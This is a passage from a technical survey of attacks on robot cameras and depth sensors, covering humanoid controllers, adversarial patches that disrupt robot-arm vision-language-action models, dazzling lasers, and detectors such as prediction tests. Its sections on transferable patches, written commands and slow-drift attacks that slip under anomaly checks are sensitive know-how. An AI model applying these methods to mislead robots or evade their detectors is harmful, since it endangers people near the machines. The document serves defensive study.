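*CAP* (2026) presents a controller for the Unitree G1 that always uses depth images and body readings together, with no step that checks whether the images are reliable. One neural network receives both inputs ten times per second and was trained to reconstruct a clean depth image from a damaged one. A separate network summarizes recent body readings 50 times per second. The controller combines the outputs of the two networks, and their influence on the leg movements changes gradually as the images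 get worse.

The team trained CAP in simulation with five kinds of damage:

- random errors in the measured distances
- scattered pixels with no valid reading
- rectangular blocks with false distances, to imitate dirt on the lens
- a covered strip along one edge of the image
- loss of the whole image for part or all of a run

During training, the team also sometimes blanked or scrambled the output of the network that reconstructs the images, or replaced it with the output from another simulated robot. This taught the controller not to depend on the reconstruction alone.

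In simulation, CAP succeeded in 99.6% of runs with clean images and 97.9% with heavily damaged ones, averaged over stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles. A comparison system that switched completely between vision and blind walking succeeded in only 20.1% of runs with damaged images. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of blending, because the switching system had trained on almost clean images. After the same training on damaged images as CAP, it succeeded in 86.3% of runs with heavily damaged images, compared with 97.6% for CAP in the same test. Most of the original difference therefore came from the training. Unlike VB-Com, the switching system also looked for errors in the reconstructed image, so its results are weak evidence of how VB-Com would compare with CAP.

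The team simulated a completely covered camera only on stairs, where CAP succeeded in 93.8% of runs. The real G1, which carried a RealSense D435i depth camera, made five attempts under each condition and showed a similar contrast between stairs and other terrain.

| Camera | Stairs | Platform | Gap | Mixed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partly covered | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
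| Fully covered | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with a partly covered image, which is good evidence that CAP can use the part that remains visible. The individual results are less precise, since five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate of only about 50%.

CAP can also fill in missing terrain wrongly. When the robot climbed stairs with its camera covered and reached flat ground, it took one more high step, as if the stairs continued. A version trained without the scrambled output took two extra high steps. This is fairly harmless on a flat floor, but the same mistake at the top of a descending staircase could be much worse.

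A believable false surface might be harder for CAP to handle than missing information. The rectangular blocks used in training appear at random, but a false step caused by a stereo error could stay in one place and look larger as the robot approaches, as a real step would. *CAP* acknowledges that large geometric errors unlike those in training could make the reconstructed image unreliable, and leaves estimating its reliability to future work.

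### RPL and masked images

Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *RPL*, also trained a G1 with partly hidden images, but did so to prepare it for real staircases, which can be narrower than their simulated terrain. They filled the sides of the depth images with random distances so that the controller would learn to walk using mainly the centre.

In simulation, the robot completed a course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones in all ten attempts forwards and all ten backwards. Without masking, it succeeded in two attempts forwards and none backwards. A controller can therefore learn to tolerate unreliable parts of an image, such as glare at one side. But the experiments didn't include a dazzled camera, and the masks left the most important part of the image clear.

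The real robot had a depth camera at the front and another at the back. RPL gives more weight to the camera facing the direction of travel and suppresses the other. In simulation, this stopped irrelevant terrain behind the robot from disturbing its steps, and it might also reduce the effect of a bright light from behind. But it makes the robot more dependent on the front camera, and if that camera fails, the rear one cannot show the ground ahead.

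The real robot completed six of ten runs of the full course, each about 200 m long. Two runs failed when a foot landed near the edge of a stepping stone, and one when a foot landed near the side of the stairs. The fourth failed when a swinging 2 kg load threw the robot off balance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misplaced steps to small noise or drift. These missteps are closer to direct evidence for Sabouri's argument than anything the survey cites, although the team did not measure the error in each step.

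### Where blind walking cannot help

Blind walking works best where there is ground wherever the foot lands. On regular stairs, a robot can feel the height of one step and expect the next to be similar. At a gap or the edge of a platform, the foot may make contact too late or not at all.

RPL's stepping stones are 25 cm long, with 60 cm gaps between them. A 21 cm foot rests entirely on a stone only if the heel lands within a 4 cm stretch, which a step of random length would do about 5% of the time (4 cm in every 85 cm). A robot could manage with part of its foot on a stone, or remember where the stones were, but it could not find them reliably by touch while walking at normal speed.

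Differences in training probably explain some of why VB-Com recovered from an unseen gap while CAP failed five times with a covered camera. VB-Com's blind controller had practised crossing gaps and learned to take a longer step after missing the ground. The CAP team limited total image loss on gaps and platforms during training, so its controller had little practice at crossing them blind. Better training might help with some gaps, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if no suitable foothold is within reach.

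Blind walking also doesn't protect people nearby. In one test of VB-Com, a person moved quickly towards the G1, and the robot changed direction only after colliding with them. Ren and colleagues trained the G1 to reach out with its hands and feel for obstacles, which may be acceptable when the obstacle is a wall but not when it is a child. A robot that has lost its vision should probably walk only as far as it needs to stop safely.

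### Evidence of attacks on walking humanoids

There appears to be no published test of a light attack on a walking humanoid, although one may exist outside the research literature. The closest experiment is a demonstration in *CAP*, in which a flash left large parts of the G1's depth images without valid distances. CAP's reconstruction preserved the main shape of the terrain. But *CAP* gives no success rate for this test, and the flash removed distances instead of creating a convincing false surface.

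*SoK*, an August 2025 review of humanoid security, found no major publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) have since used only ordinary task requests to make a real humanoid, a Unitree G1, collide. They targeted its safety filter, software that changes the robot's movements when they would bring it too close to an obstacle. A seemingly harmless request, such as fetching a glass of water on the way, can put the robot in a position from which the filter can't prevent a collision when the original task resumes.

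Bao and colleagues succeeded against all seven filters they tested, in simulation and on the G1, without interfering with the robot's sensors. But such a filter needs the distance to each obstacle, and normally leaves the robot's movements unchanged while that distance seems safe. If a depth camera measured a person 0.5 m away as being 2 m away, the filter might not intervene.

The risk from light and patterns is therefore inferred from other evidence. Researchers have made the RealSense D415 and D435 measure false distances, and the G1 uses the D435i, a version of the D435 with an added motion sensor. Laser light and projected images have made real robot arms fail at simple tasks. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, ordinary depth errors could stop a humanoid from crossing stairs and gaps.

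Some everyday surfaces could produce the same kind of error. On the example stereo camera, bars 4 cm apart repeat every 16 pixels at a distance of 1 m. If the software matches a bar with the one next to it, the surface appears to be either 0.7 m or 1.7 m away. The infrared dots that a RealSense camera projects may help it find the right match. Metal stairs and walkways often have gratings like this, and walking a robot over one would be a practical first test because it requires no attacker and the robot can start in a safety harness.

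## Which results carry over between robots and outside the laboratory

Most of the evidence about humanoids comes from tests on other machines. A result can carry over to another robot if the two robots use the same camera, software that makes the same assumption about the scene, or controllers with similar image encoders, the neural networks that turn a picture into numbers. Whether an attack works outside the laboratory depends on distance, lighting and speed.

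### The same camera in different robots

A RealSense depth camera calculates distances on its own processor, before the robot's software receives them. If stripes cause a wrong match, any robot with that camera gets the wrong distance. Researchers measured false distances with the D435, which is a good reason to test the Unitree G1, since it carries the closely related D435i.

Two robots can use the same camera for different things. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) mounted a D435i on the wrist of a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Their controller used images rather than depth measurements, so false depth would probably not have affected it.

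Whether an attack carries over also depends on the software around the sensor. Domeke and colleagues used the Raspberry Pi HQ Camera as their comparison without HDR. Its sensor can capture several exposures for HDR, but the standard Raspberry Pi software doesn't support this mode. Another product with the same sensor could merge exposures and be open to an attack on HDR fusion that wouldn't work on the Raspberry Pi camera.

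### The same assumption in different products

DoubleStar misled two depth cameras and a drone, each from a different manufacturer. All three rely on the assumption that similar bright spots in the left and right images belong to the same object. This is good evidence that an attack on a basic assumption can work across products.

FLASH exploits the assumption that light stays steady between exposures, and its effects differed widely between cameras. The Wyze camera's median frame was 43% darker than under continuous light, while the Raspberry Pi AI Camera's was about 4.5 times as bright. The onn camera's median frame was only 5% darker, but the contrast between the target and its background fell by almost half. Developers who know that a camera relies on steady light therefore have a reason to test it, but they can't use another camera's results to predict how it will fail.

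### Similar image encoders in different controllers

Lee and colleagues computed a texture for a mustard bottle using a controller with a ResNet18 encoder. In simulation, the controller moved a gripper to the bottle instead of the intended soup can in 79% of runs. The team then tested controllers with other encoders without adapting the texture to them. The rate was 71% with ResNet34 (a deeper network of the same design), 60% with VGG16 and 57% with Inception-v3.

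The most similar encoder was the easiest to mislead, so similarity probably helps an attack carry over. But the bottle also worked on quite different encoders more than half the time. The controllers may have learned to look for similar features because they all had to find the same can.

Other patterns hardly carry over between models. FlyTrap's umbrellas designed to draw a drone in gradually rarely worked on other trackers, and L-HAWK's attack for creating false objects did not carry over from YOLO to Faster R-CNN.

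### One patch against five controllers

In *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues tested whether a single patch could disrupt robot-arm controllers it was not made for. They designed the patch with full knowledge of one controller, FastWAM, a world action model. Controllers of this type draw on predictions of how the scene will change. They then used the same patch against two other world action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and pi0.

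The patch is a 25 cm square on the table beneath an object the robot has to move. The team computed its colours to make the numbers inside FastWAM, just before the model turns them into movements, differ as much as possible from their normal values. One patch can disrupt many tasks because it isn't designed to cause a particular wrong movement. The team made two versions, using a different measure of the difference for each.

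Each controller made 400 attempts per condition in the LIBERO simulator. As a control, the team put a patch with a random pattern in the same place.

| Controller | Success without a patch | With a random patch | With the two computed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used for the design) | 96% | 62% | 33% and 35% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 37% and 42% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 39% and 41% |
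| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 49% and 50% |
| pi0 | 93% | 76% | 24% and 26% |

On the four controllers the attacker had not seen, the average success rate fell from 97% to about 38% with the computed patch, but only to 86% with the random patch. Most of the loss therefore came from the computed pattern rather than from the presence of an unfamiliar object on the table. The computed patch did more damage to pi0 than to FastWAM, although pi0 is a different type of model. A shared design is therefore very unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the cause is still unknown because the team did not compare controllers that share an encoder with controllers that do not.

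The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. When the team moved the computed patches to three other places on the table, the controllers succeeded in 50% to 91% of attempts. The computed patches were also weak in some groups of tasks. In those that test spatial arrangement, Cosmos Policy still succeeded 74% and 82% of the time, compared with 89% with the random patch.

An attacker can choose which object the robot fails to handle by changing the position of the patch. In six tasks with two movable objects, the team placed the patch under the second one. The robots completed 10 of 300 attempts with one version and 7 of 300 with the other. In almost nine out of ten failures, they had already handled the first object correctly. A robot could appear to work normally until it reached the object the attacker had chosen.

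The team also printed both patches and found that they disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for this test. All the figures for unseen controllers come from the simulator where the team designed the patch. They show that the patch carries over between controllers, but are weaker evidence that it would work in another room with different objects and lighting.

### Objects for a moving camera

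A flat patch has a weakness against a camera on a robot's wrist, because the viewing angle changes as the arm moves. The patch's apparent area shrinks with the cosine of that angle, to half at 60° from straight ahead and about a sixth at 80°. A bottle or a box looks about the same size from the side.

Lee and colleagues compared a textured object with a flat patch optimized in the same way. Seen almost face-on, the object attracted the gripper in 78% of runs and the patch in 73%. At angles between 60° and 70°, the rates were 40% and 15%.

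A moving camera can also lose sight of the attack. When the texture was designed only to disturb the robot's movements, the robot failed to reach its target in just 15% of runs, because it recovered once the object was out of view. When the texture was designed to draw the gripper towards the object, the object stayed in view and the robot failed in 82% of runs.

The team then tested printed objects on the real Fetch robot, with 30 trials for each combination of two shapes and two scenes. The gripper went to the wrong object in 71 of 120 trials (59%), compared with 74% in simulation. This gap between simulation and reality is much smaller than in *Phantom Menace*, perhaps because the team had varied the lighting while computing the textures.

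The attack on the real robot was less reliable in difficult conditions. With 40% to 70% of the object hidden, the gripper went to it in 37% to 43% of trials. The rate was 47% to 57% in steady dim or bright light, but only 33% to 37% under changing light from a monitor. The task was simple, since the robot only had to bring its gripper within 10 cm of the target. The paper gives no failure rate for the real robot with an ordinary object in the same place, so some failures may have had other causes.

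### What a stranger could do to a moving robot

The table compares the conditions of the main tests. The distance is the attacker's distance from the camera during the attack.

| Attack | Robot | Attacker's distance | Surrounding light | Knowledge needed | Real or simulated | Closed-loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleStar (two lights) | DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 | Up to 13 m at night, 8 m by day | Night or overcast day | Black-box | Real | Yes, at 1 m/s |
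| FlyTrap (umbrella) | Three commercial drones | About 2 to 12 m at the start | Enough to show the pattern | Black-box | Real | Yes |
| FLASH (pulsed light), Domeke and colleagues | Eight cameras, one of them in a parked car | 2 to 3 m | Strongest in near darkness | Black-box | Real | No |
| Scratched lens, He and colleagues | Two fixed cameras facing a car | Touches the lens beforehand, then absent | Headlights at night or glints by day | Approximate camera and model type | Real | No |
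| Infrared lights, You and colleagues | Camera at a laboratory track | 0.3 to 1.2 m | Weaker in bright surroundings | The network's outputs | Real | No |
| *Phantom Menace* (six camera attacks) | Franka Panda arm | Same room | Indoor | Black-box | Both | Yes |
| Patch under an object, Liu and colleagues | Robot arms | Absent | Simulated | Full knowledge of a different controller | Mostly simulated | Yes |
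| Textured object, Lee and colleagues | Fetch arm | Absent | Dim to bright | White-box; other encoders in simulation | Both | Yes |

A stranger could probably disturb a slow, nearby drone that relies on its cameras. Small drones that follow a person are most at risk because they already fly about 2 m from that person. FlyTrap brought two such models to within half a metre in most flights.

Speed makes an attack from the ground much harder. A drone flying at 1 m/s, as in the DoubleStar test, takes 8 seconds to cross that attack's 8 m daytime range. A Skydio X10 at 16 m/s would cross it in half a second. L-HAWK's laser reached 50 m, but the car in that test moved at only 5 km/h. In simulation, FLASH's effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m.

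Robot arms are easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker can leave an object behind. Printed patterns also work in ordinary room light, whereas many light attacks fade in bright light. A stranger would still have to get the object into the robot's workspace, which is harder in a factory than in a shop or hospital. The simplest attack may be a written command on a sheet of paper, since it requires no computed pattern.

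The evidence is much weaker for robots with several kinds of sensor. *SoK*, a review by Zhang and colleagues of attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against sensor fusion. An attack that hides an object from the camera may fail if LiDAR still detects the object.

Complete driving systems also contain simple safeguards that laboratory versions leave out. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that makes prediction software expect a parked car to move. The open-source driving system Apollo would not make this prediction, because it can switch prediction off for slow or stationary objects. Nearby objects, which matter most for sudden braking, are also harder to falsify because they fill more of the picture.

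### Accidents and military use

The cause of an accident can be hard to establish even when it happens in difficult light. In the Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles, investigators would need the camera images and the software's detections from the seconds before each impact to separate the effect of flashing lights from that of driver distraction.

Deliberate dazzling of drones has moved beyond the laboratory, at least in equipment and training. The US Navy has installed a laser called ODIN (Optical Dazzling Interdictor, Navy) on the destroyer USS Dewey to counter drones, according to NAVSEA's *Navy leverages workforce; delivers C-ISR capability rapidly to surface fleet* (2020). ODIN disrupts a drone's cameras instead of destroying the aircraft. Army Recognition reports that the Navy announced the end of the first operational training cycle on 12 May 2026. Sailors learned to track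 targets with the laser, operate it and repair it.

The Navy put ODIN on eight ships and later moved one unit to a training centre, according to Soha's *Mỹ triển khai tàu khu trục Mỹ trang bị laser*, which relays a report by the military news site The War Zone. Two of the ships were supporting operations against Iran. Keller (2026) writes in *The US Navy is full speed ahead on building a laser fleet* that the plan to put a laser on every ship may take longer than expected.

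Its use in combat is less certain. Official footage shows USS Spruance firing cruise missiles during the Iran operation with ODIN on board, but 陳, in *戰斧之外還有雷射 美軍驅逐艦搭載ODIN現身對伊行動*, notes that there was no official word on whether the crew used the laser. Bahtic (2026), in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, reports that the ship destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship missiles during its deployment. This does not show that ODIN worked, because the ship has other weapons and a dazzler is not meant to destroy its target.

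Military officials said a high-energy laser had taken down 11 drones at the US-Mexico border in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. Such a laser can bring down a drone by damaging the aircraft, so its success is little evidence of how vulnerable the camera is.

Manufacturers make stronger claims for dazzlers. The American company NUBURU reports that it completely suppressed the cameras of two types of drone in an indoor trial in Italy. One drone failed to detect the person it was supposed to find, even when that person came within 20 m, according to OKDIARIO's *The US has a laser that leaves enemy drones flying blind*. The trial reached 100 m, the length of the building. NUBURU expects the system to work from about 1 km, based on calculations rather than an outdoor test. Dust, fog and moving air could all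 weaken the beam. The company acknowledges that it still has safety work and testing to do.

The indoor result is plausible because a strong light can saturate any ordinary camera. It does not show that the laser could follow a fast drone outdoors or stop one that navigates by other sensors.

### Would an attacker choose something simpler?

One objection to all of this research is that attackers have simpler options. Somebody who wants to stop a robot can put tape over its camera, throw a blanket over it or stand in its way, and gains little by using a laser instead. Covering the camera stopped the G1, which was running CAP's controller, everywhere except on stairs.

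Lasers are also difficult to aim. *Why you should never point a laser pointer at a security camera* (Valero de Urquia, 2026) reports that testers found it very difficult to hold a laser on a camera by hand from about 1.5 m away. An error of 1° moves the beam by 2.6 cm at that distance and by 87 cm at 50 m. A casual attacker with a laser pointer is therefore unlikely to keep a drone's camera dazzled, although a brief hit could still disturb its exposure control.

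The objection is weaker for a drone in the air, because nobody can reach its lens. Jamming its radio link cuts it off from its pilot, but a drone that steers itself by its cameras may continue on its route or fly home. This is partly why armed forces want dazzlers as well as jammers. Radio jamming by private individuals is also illegal in many countries.

It is weakest against attacks that deceive a robot instead of stopping it. A covered lens is easy to notice, but a robot misled by a patch may continue working and pick up the wrong object. Such an attack can also take little computation. Lee and colleagues computed a texture in about five hours on one graphics card, and anyone could then print copies. The scratches that He and colleagues designed using only public driving images still shifted distance estimates on real cameras, so an attacker would not need to practise on the target's own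 camera.

Printed patterns, written commands and altered lenses are therefore more realistic threats from ordinary strangers than lasers are. Tracking a moving camera with a laser makes more sense for an armed force, which can afford the equipment and often has to act from a distance.

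## Detecting false images and keeping the robot safe

A robot cannot keep every false light or pattern away from its cameras, so its software has to detect when an image is wrong. The software can look for signs of interference in the image, or compare it with earlier images, images from other cameras and readings from other kinds of sensor. It also needs a safe response, because detecting a false image does not restore the missing information.

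### Checks within one camera

The simplest checks count saturated pixels or measure contrast and sharpness. They take little computation and work well against blinding, but they miss a false object if its image is sharp. An HDR camera can also reject an exposure that does not fit the others.

Many sensors have a few pixels behind an opaque cover, which measure the signal present without light. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) uses these pixels to detect electrical interference. Simple statistics, such as the pixels' maximum and standard deviation, revealed the interference even with 1% of the rows. With the threshold set so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, both rates were below 10%. The check would probably miss a laser or a patch, because light does not reach the covered pixels.

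To detect laser attacks, software has to examine the picture itself. In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied lasers with fixed settings, which are easier to use than earlier attacks that needed constant adjustment. The lasers added bright streaks or green circular patterns to the picture, which made object recognition less accurate. Basic image filters and colour analysis can find the obvious patterns, but finding subtler ones requires analysing their shape. The team combined both methods in a detector that runs in real time on a compact computer.

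Solanki and colleagues report an accuracy of more than 90%. Accuracy counts missed attacks and false alarms together, so it does not show how often the detector would raise false alarms in normal operation. If it flagged 1% of clean frames from a camera recording 30 frames per second, it would raise 18 false alarms a minute.

### Checks between cameras

When images from two cameras conflict, it may not be clear which camera is wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore used three sensors, either three cameras or two cameras and a LiDAR. Their software calculates two disparity maps for the same picture from different pairs of sensors. It counts a pixel as inconsistent if the two disparities differ by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%, and raises an alarm if too many pixels are inconsistent.

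The team set the threshold so that 1% of normal images would trigger an alarm. At that threshold, the method detected 99.89% of attacks with the LiDAR and 99.97% with three cameras. Comparing whole objects instead of pixels detected only 60% to 67% of attacks, because a bright spot often misses the objects or covers only part of them.

With a fourth sensor, the software can usually identify the one under attack. Suppose a robot has a LiDAR and three cameras, and the software makes three comparisons that all include camera 3. If only the LiDAR is wrong, the two comparisons that include it fail and the third passes. If all three fail, camera 3 must be at fault. This worked in 98% of cases, but it assumes that only one sensor is under attack, and a single bright light in front of a robot could reach all three cameras.

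The tests used recorded driving data with simulated attacks. The light spots had a radius of at least half the picture's height, so the detection rate could be lower for a small false shape. The three-camera version must run a stereo matching network twice for each check, which is a considerable load for a small drone.

### Checks over time

Real objects and scenes change in predictable ways. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, a detector that checks whether an object's movement fits its label. Adapted FlyTrap patterns evaded PercepGuard.

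In *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, Xu, Deng and Zhang also check the robot's reported movement. Their software finds corners and other distinctive points in earlier images, estimates their positions in space, and uses the reported movement to predict where they should appear next. A large average error in these predictions suggests that the reported movement is false. The software makes a similar check on the points inside each detected object.

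The method detected up to 99.5% of attacks within 100 ms and runs on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. In the driving simulator, however, the team inserted false positions and objects directly into the software, leaving intact the camera images that the method uses as evidence. If a moving pattern fills the view and the robot estimates its movement from the same camera, the prediction and the image may match because both reflect the same false movement.

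A second program does not solve this problem if it uses the same images. *BatMobility* points out that optical flow, visual odometry and visual SLAM all fail in darkness and over ground without visible details. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that the images are accurate.

### Testing a measurement against a prediction

Navigation software on many drones already makes a more general check. It predicts each measurement from the drone's last estimated state and its motion sensors, and then calculates how unusual the actual measurement is:

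d² = vᵀS⁻¹v

Here v is the difference between the measurement and the prediction. It is a list of numbers if the sensor measures several things, and vᵀ is the same list written as a row. S describes the expected spread of these differences and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, gives less weight to differences that are normally large.

With a single measurement, d² is the difference divided by its standard deviation, squared. Suppose a hovering drone expects a speed of zero, its optical flow sensor measures 0.4 m/s, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.1 m/s. Then d² is 4², or 16. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a correct measurement gives a d² above 10.8 only once in a thousand times, so the software can reject this one with some confidence.

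For two independent measurements, the corresponding limit is 13.8. Differences of three and two standard deviations give 9 + 4 = 13 and just pass.

PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, applies a test of this kind to every measurement that corrects its estimates, and developers set the limit in standard deviations. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, rejects a measurement when its test ratio exceeds 1. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* documentation, the ratio is typically below 0.3 in flight with good sensors. The test adds little computation because the autopilot already calculates most of the necessary numbers for navigation.

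S includes the uncertainty of the prediction, which grows while the software rejects measurements. If the standard deviation in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.4 m/s, the same false speed gives a d² of 1 and passes. An attacker may therefore succeed by continuing the attack long enough.

PX4 also limits how long it will reject readings from its main source of height. If that source is a downward distance sensor and its readings disagree with the prediction for 5 seconds, the autopilot resets its height to the sensor's reading. If it has another source of height, it marks the distance sensor as faulty instead. Resetting makes sense after an ordinary estimation error, but the test offers little protection against a persistent false reading when there is no second source of height.

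### Why gradual errors get through

A sudden jump produces a large v before the software has accepted any of the error. When the error grows gradually, the software accepts each small step and bases its next prediction on an estimate that is already slightly wrong. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains that such tests therefore raise no alarm until the accumulated error is large.

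For example, suppose a drone's software corrects its estimated position by a tenth of v in every frame, and v normally has a standard deviation of 10 cm. A sudden false jump of 3 m gives a d² of 900. If the false position instead moves by 1 cm per frame, v settles at about 10 cm and d² at about 1, but after 10 seconds at 30 frames per second the estimate is wrong by almost 3 m.

In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023), Khazraei, Meng and Pajic found the same weakness in a simulated drone that followed a ground vehicle and landed on it. They falsified the camera images and the other sensor readings together, starting with a tiny error that grew in a way consistent with real movement. The drone went 3 m off course, but the prediction test raised an alarm only about 1% of the time, no more often than without an attack. A neural network trained to detect anomalies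 did hardly any better. When the initial error was much larger, the prediction test's alarm rate rose to 26% in one task and 55% in the other.

The attacker in this study had access to the drone's data. Somebody with a lamp or a projector can usually change only the images, which then no longer match the motion sensors and satellite positioning. When Khazraei and colleagues falsified only the images in one task, the test raised alarms only 1% of the time for a deviation of 0.2 m, but 79% of the time for 0.4 m and always for 0.6 m. These results are good evidence for comparing cameras with independent sensors, although the drone was simulated.

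Motion sensors have small constant errors, which an autopilot estimates and corrects in flight. An attacker can exploit this correction. If a pattern on the floor accelerates at 0.05 m/s², it looks much like an accelerometer error of that size, and the software may wrongly correct the accelerometer. After 10 seconds, the pattern is moving at 0.5 m/s.

Adding up differences over time helps detect slow errors. In the earlier example, v is always about 10 cm in the same direction. If the normal errors are independent, their average over 30 frames has a standard deviation of 1.8 cm, so a steady 10 cm stands out clearly after one second. An attacker can respond by moving ten times more slowly. The average then takes about 30 seconds to reach even three standard deviations, and by then the position is wrong by 0.9 m. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VIMU*, note that recent attacks on robots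 exploit the characteristics of detectors to get past them.

### What other sensors add and miss

The best sensor for checking a camera is one that the same interference does not affect.

| Sensor | What it adds | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Accurate distances, even in darkness and to plain walls | Colours and writing; mirrors and glass confuse it |
| Radar | Distance and speed in glare, fog and darkness | Fine shapes; software often filters out stationary objects |
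| Ultrasound | Nearby objects, including glass | Anything beyond a few metres; soft materials return weak echoes |
| Touch and joint sensors | Contact and the position of the robot's own body | Everything the robot has not yet touched |

All of these sensors have weaknesses. *ReAL* (Solanki, Beirne and colleagues, 2025) examines the errors that reflective surfaces cause in LiDAR, and Li and colleagues describe attacks that use false signals or jamming against ultrasonic sensors and radar. In the 2021 study of optical attacks, a vehicle detector reported an obstacle in 986 of 1,000 cases when researchers added a false object to LiDAR data.

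Sensor fusion can pass such errors on. It usually gives each measurement a weight of one divided by the square of its standard deviation. Suppose a person is 2 m away, and the standard deviation is 0.5 m for the camera and 0.1 m for the LiDAR. The LiDAR then has 25 times the camera's weight. If the camera wrongly measures 10 m, the combined distance is 2.3 m and the robot can still stop. If the LiDAR wrongly measures 10 m, the combined distance is 9.7 m, even though the camera is right.

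The prediction test would detect either error if the software compared the two sensors' readings before combining them. The difference of 8 m gives a d² of about 246. The test would not identify which sensor was wrong, but the robot could act on the shorter distance until the error was traced. This protects the person but causes some unnecessary stops.

Researchers have attacked the fusion itself in tests, and the results support this caution. Solanki and colleagues found that fixed laser interference with a camera also disrupted the fusion of its data with LiDAR data. Repeated patterns misled a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and hot objects misled models that combine thermal and ordinary cameras. A second sensor is therefore not enough. The software also has to recognize when sensors disagree and avoid relying too much on one of them.

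A robot arm can use its joint sensors to detect false images. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes software that calculates from the joint angles where the arm should appear in the picture. The software then uses the same formula for d² to find which parts of the picture the vision-language-action model treats as the robot, based on the model's internal features. Many adversarial patches that work across tasks either create a "phantom robot" in these features or suppress those of the real one, so the robot's location in the model no longer matches the location calculated from the joints.

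Without this defence, seven such patches reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 10% or less in every group of simulated tasks. The defence, which needs no new training, detected the patches and improved success under attack. The team also tested it on a real arm. Patches adapted to avoid detection were less effective at disrupting the arm. However, the defence might not detect a false label or a written command, because neither has to change where the model locates the arm.

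*ViSTR-GP* (2025) makes the opposite comparison, using a separate camera to check the joint angles that a robot arm reports, in case an attacker has falsified them. The camera must be secure and its calibration stable, so this method would not help against an attacker who can also interfere with the light reaching the camera.

### A detector on a small ground robot

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* includes a test on a real QCar, a small self-driving car for research. The team blinded the moving car's depth camera with a wide laser beam. They collected 88,976 samples, about half of them during attacks, and trained seven kinds of software to recognize the attacks from data on the car's state and behaviour.

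A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, performed best. It detected 89.4% of the attacked samples, and 80.1% of its alarms were correct. Given the number of samples, this means it also raised an alarm for about 22% of the normal ones.

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* reports a second test with an adjusted alarm threshold. The detector missed none of 13,902 attacked samples and raised a false alarm for 155 of 3,893 normal ones, or 4%. Changing a threshold normally reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Both error rates were lower than in the first test, so the second set of samples was probably easier. The threshold was also chosen using these same samples, which makes the 4% optimistic.

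A random forest needs little computing power, so the QCar's onboard computer could probably run it easily. The team measured a detection delay of 0.03 seconds, but that figure applies only to tampering with the car's software, which the team detected by comparing file fingerprints, and not to the laser.

### False alarms at 30 frames per second

A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so even a small error rate leads to many false alarms. The table shows what some of the rates above would mean if software checked every frame separately.

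| False alarms per check | Example | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | QCar, first test | About 23,800 |
| 4% | QCar, adjusted threshold | About 4,300 |
| 1% | Threshold in the three-sensor study | 1,080 |
| 0.1% | d² above 10.8 for one measurement | 108 |

A drone that checked six cameras separately, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, would have 648 false alarms an hour. Real attacks are presumably rare, so almost every alarm would be false, and an operator would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

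Waiting for several bad frames in a row before responding reduces the number of false alarms. If each frame had an independent 0.001 probability of error, three errors in a row would occur about once in 9,000 hours. The two extra frames take 67 ms, during which a Skydio X10 at full speed travels about 1.1 m.

But successive frames are not independent, because low sun or a dirty lens can affect hundreds of them. Suppose 0.1% of frames still cause a false alarm, but each bad frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 108 bad frames an hour would then come in about 11 groups, about 9 of them at least three frames long. The rule would give about 9 false alarms an hour instead of one in 9,000 hours. Sharifi and colleagues warn that shadows, fog and ordinary lens flare set off detectors, which matters especially here because all three tend to last.

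An attacker can also exploit the rule by disturbing only every second frame, so there are never three bad frames in a row. Counting bad frames over a longer period, such as five of the last ten, would catch this but take longer. A better way to reduce false alarms is to require evidence from a different kind of sensor, because sunlight that disrupts a camera rarely causes an error in a joint sensor at the same moment.

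### What a car, a drone and an arm can safely do

The right response depends on how the robot moves and what it can still measure.

| Robot | Reasonable first response | What it still needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Slow down, then stop away from traffic if possible | Reliable sensors for the braking distance | A collision from behind, or stopping in a dangerous place |
| Drone outdoors | Slow down and hover | Satellite positioning and a measure of height | False or missing satellite signals |
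| Drone indoors | Slow down and land soon | A measure of height and free space below | Drifting into a wall or a person |
| Fixed robot arm | Stop and hold the load | Working brakes | Trapping a person or spilling something hot |

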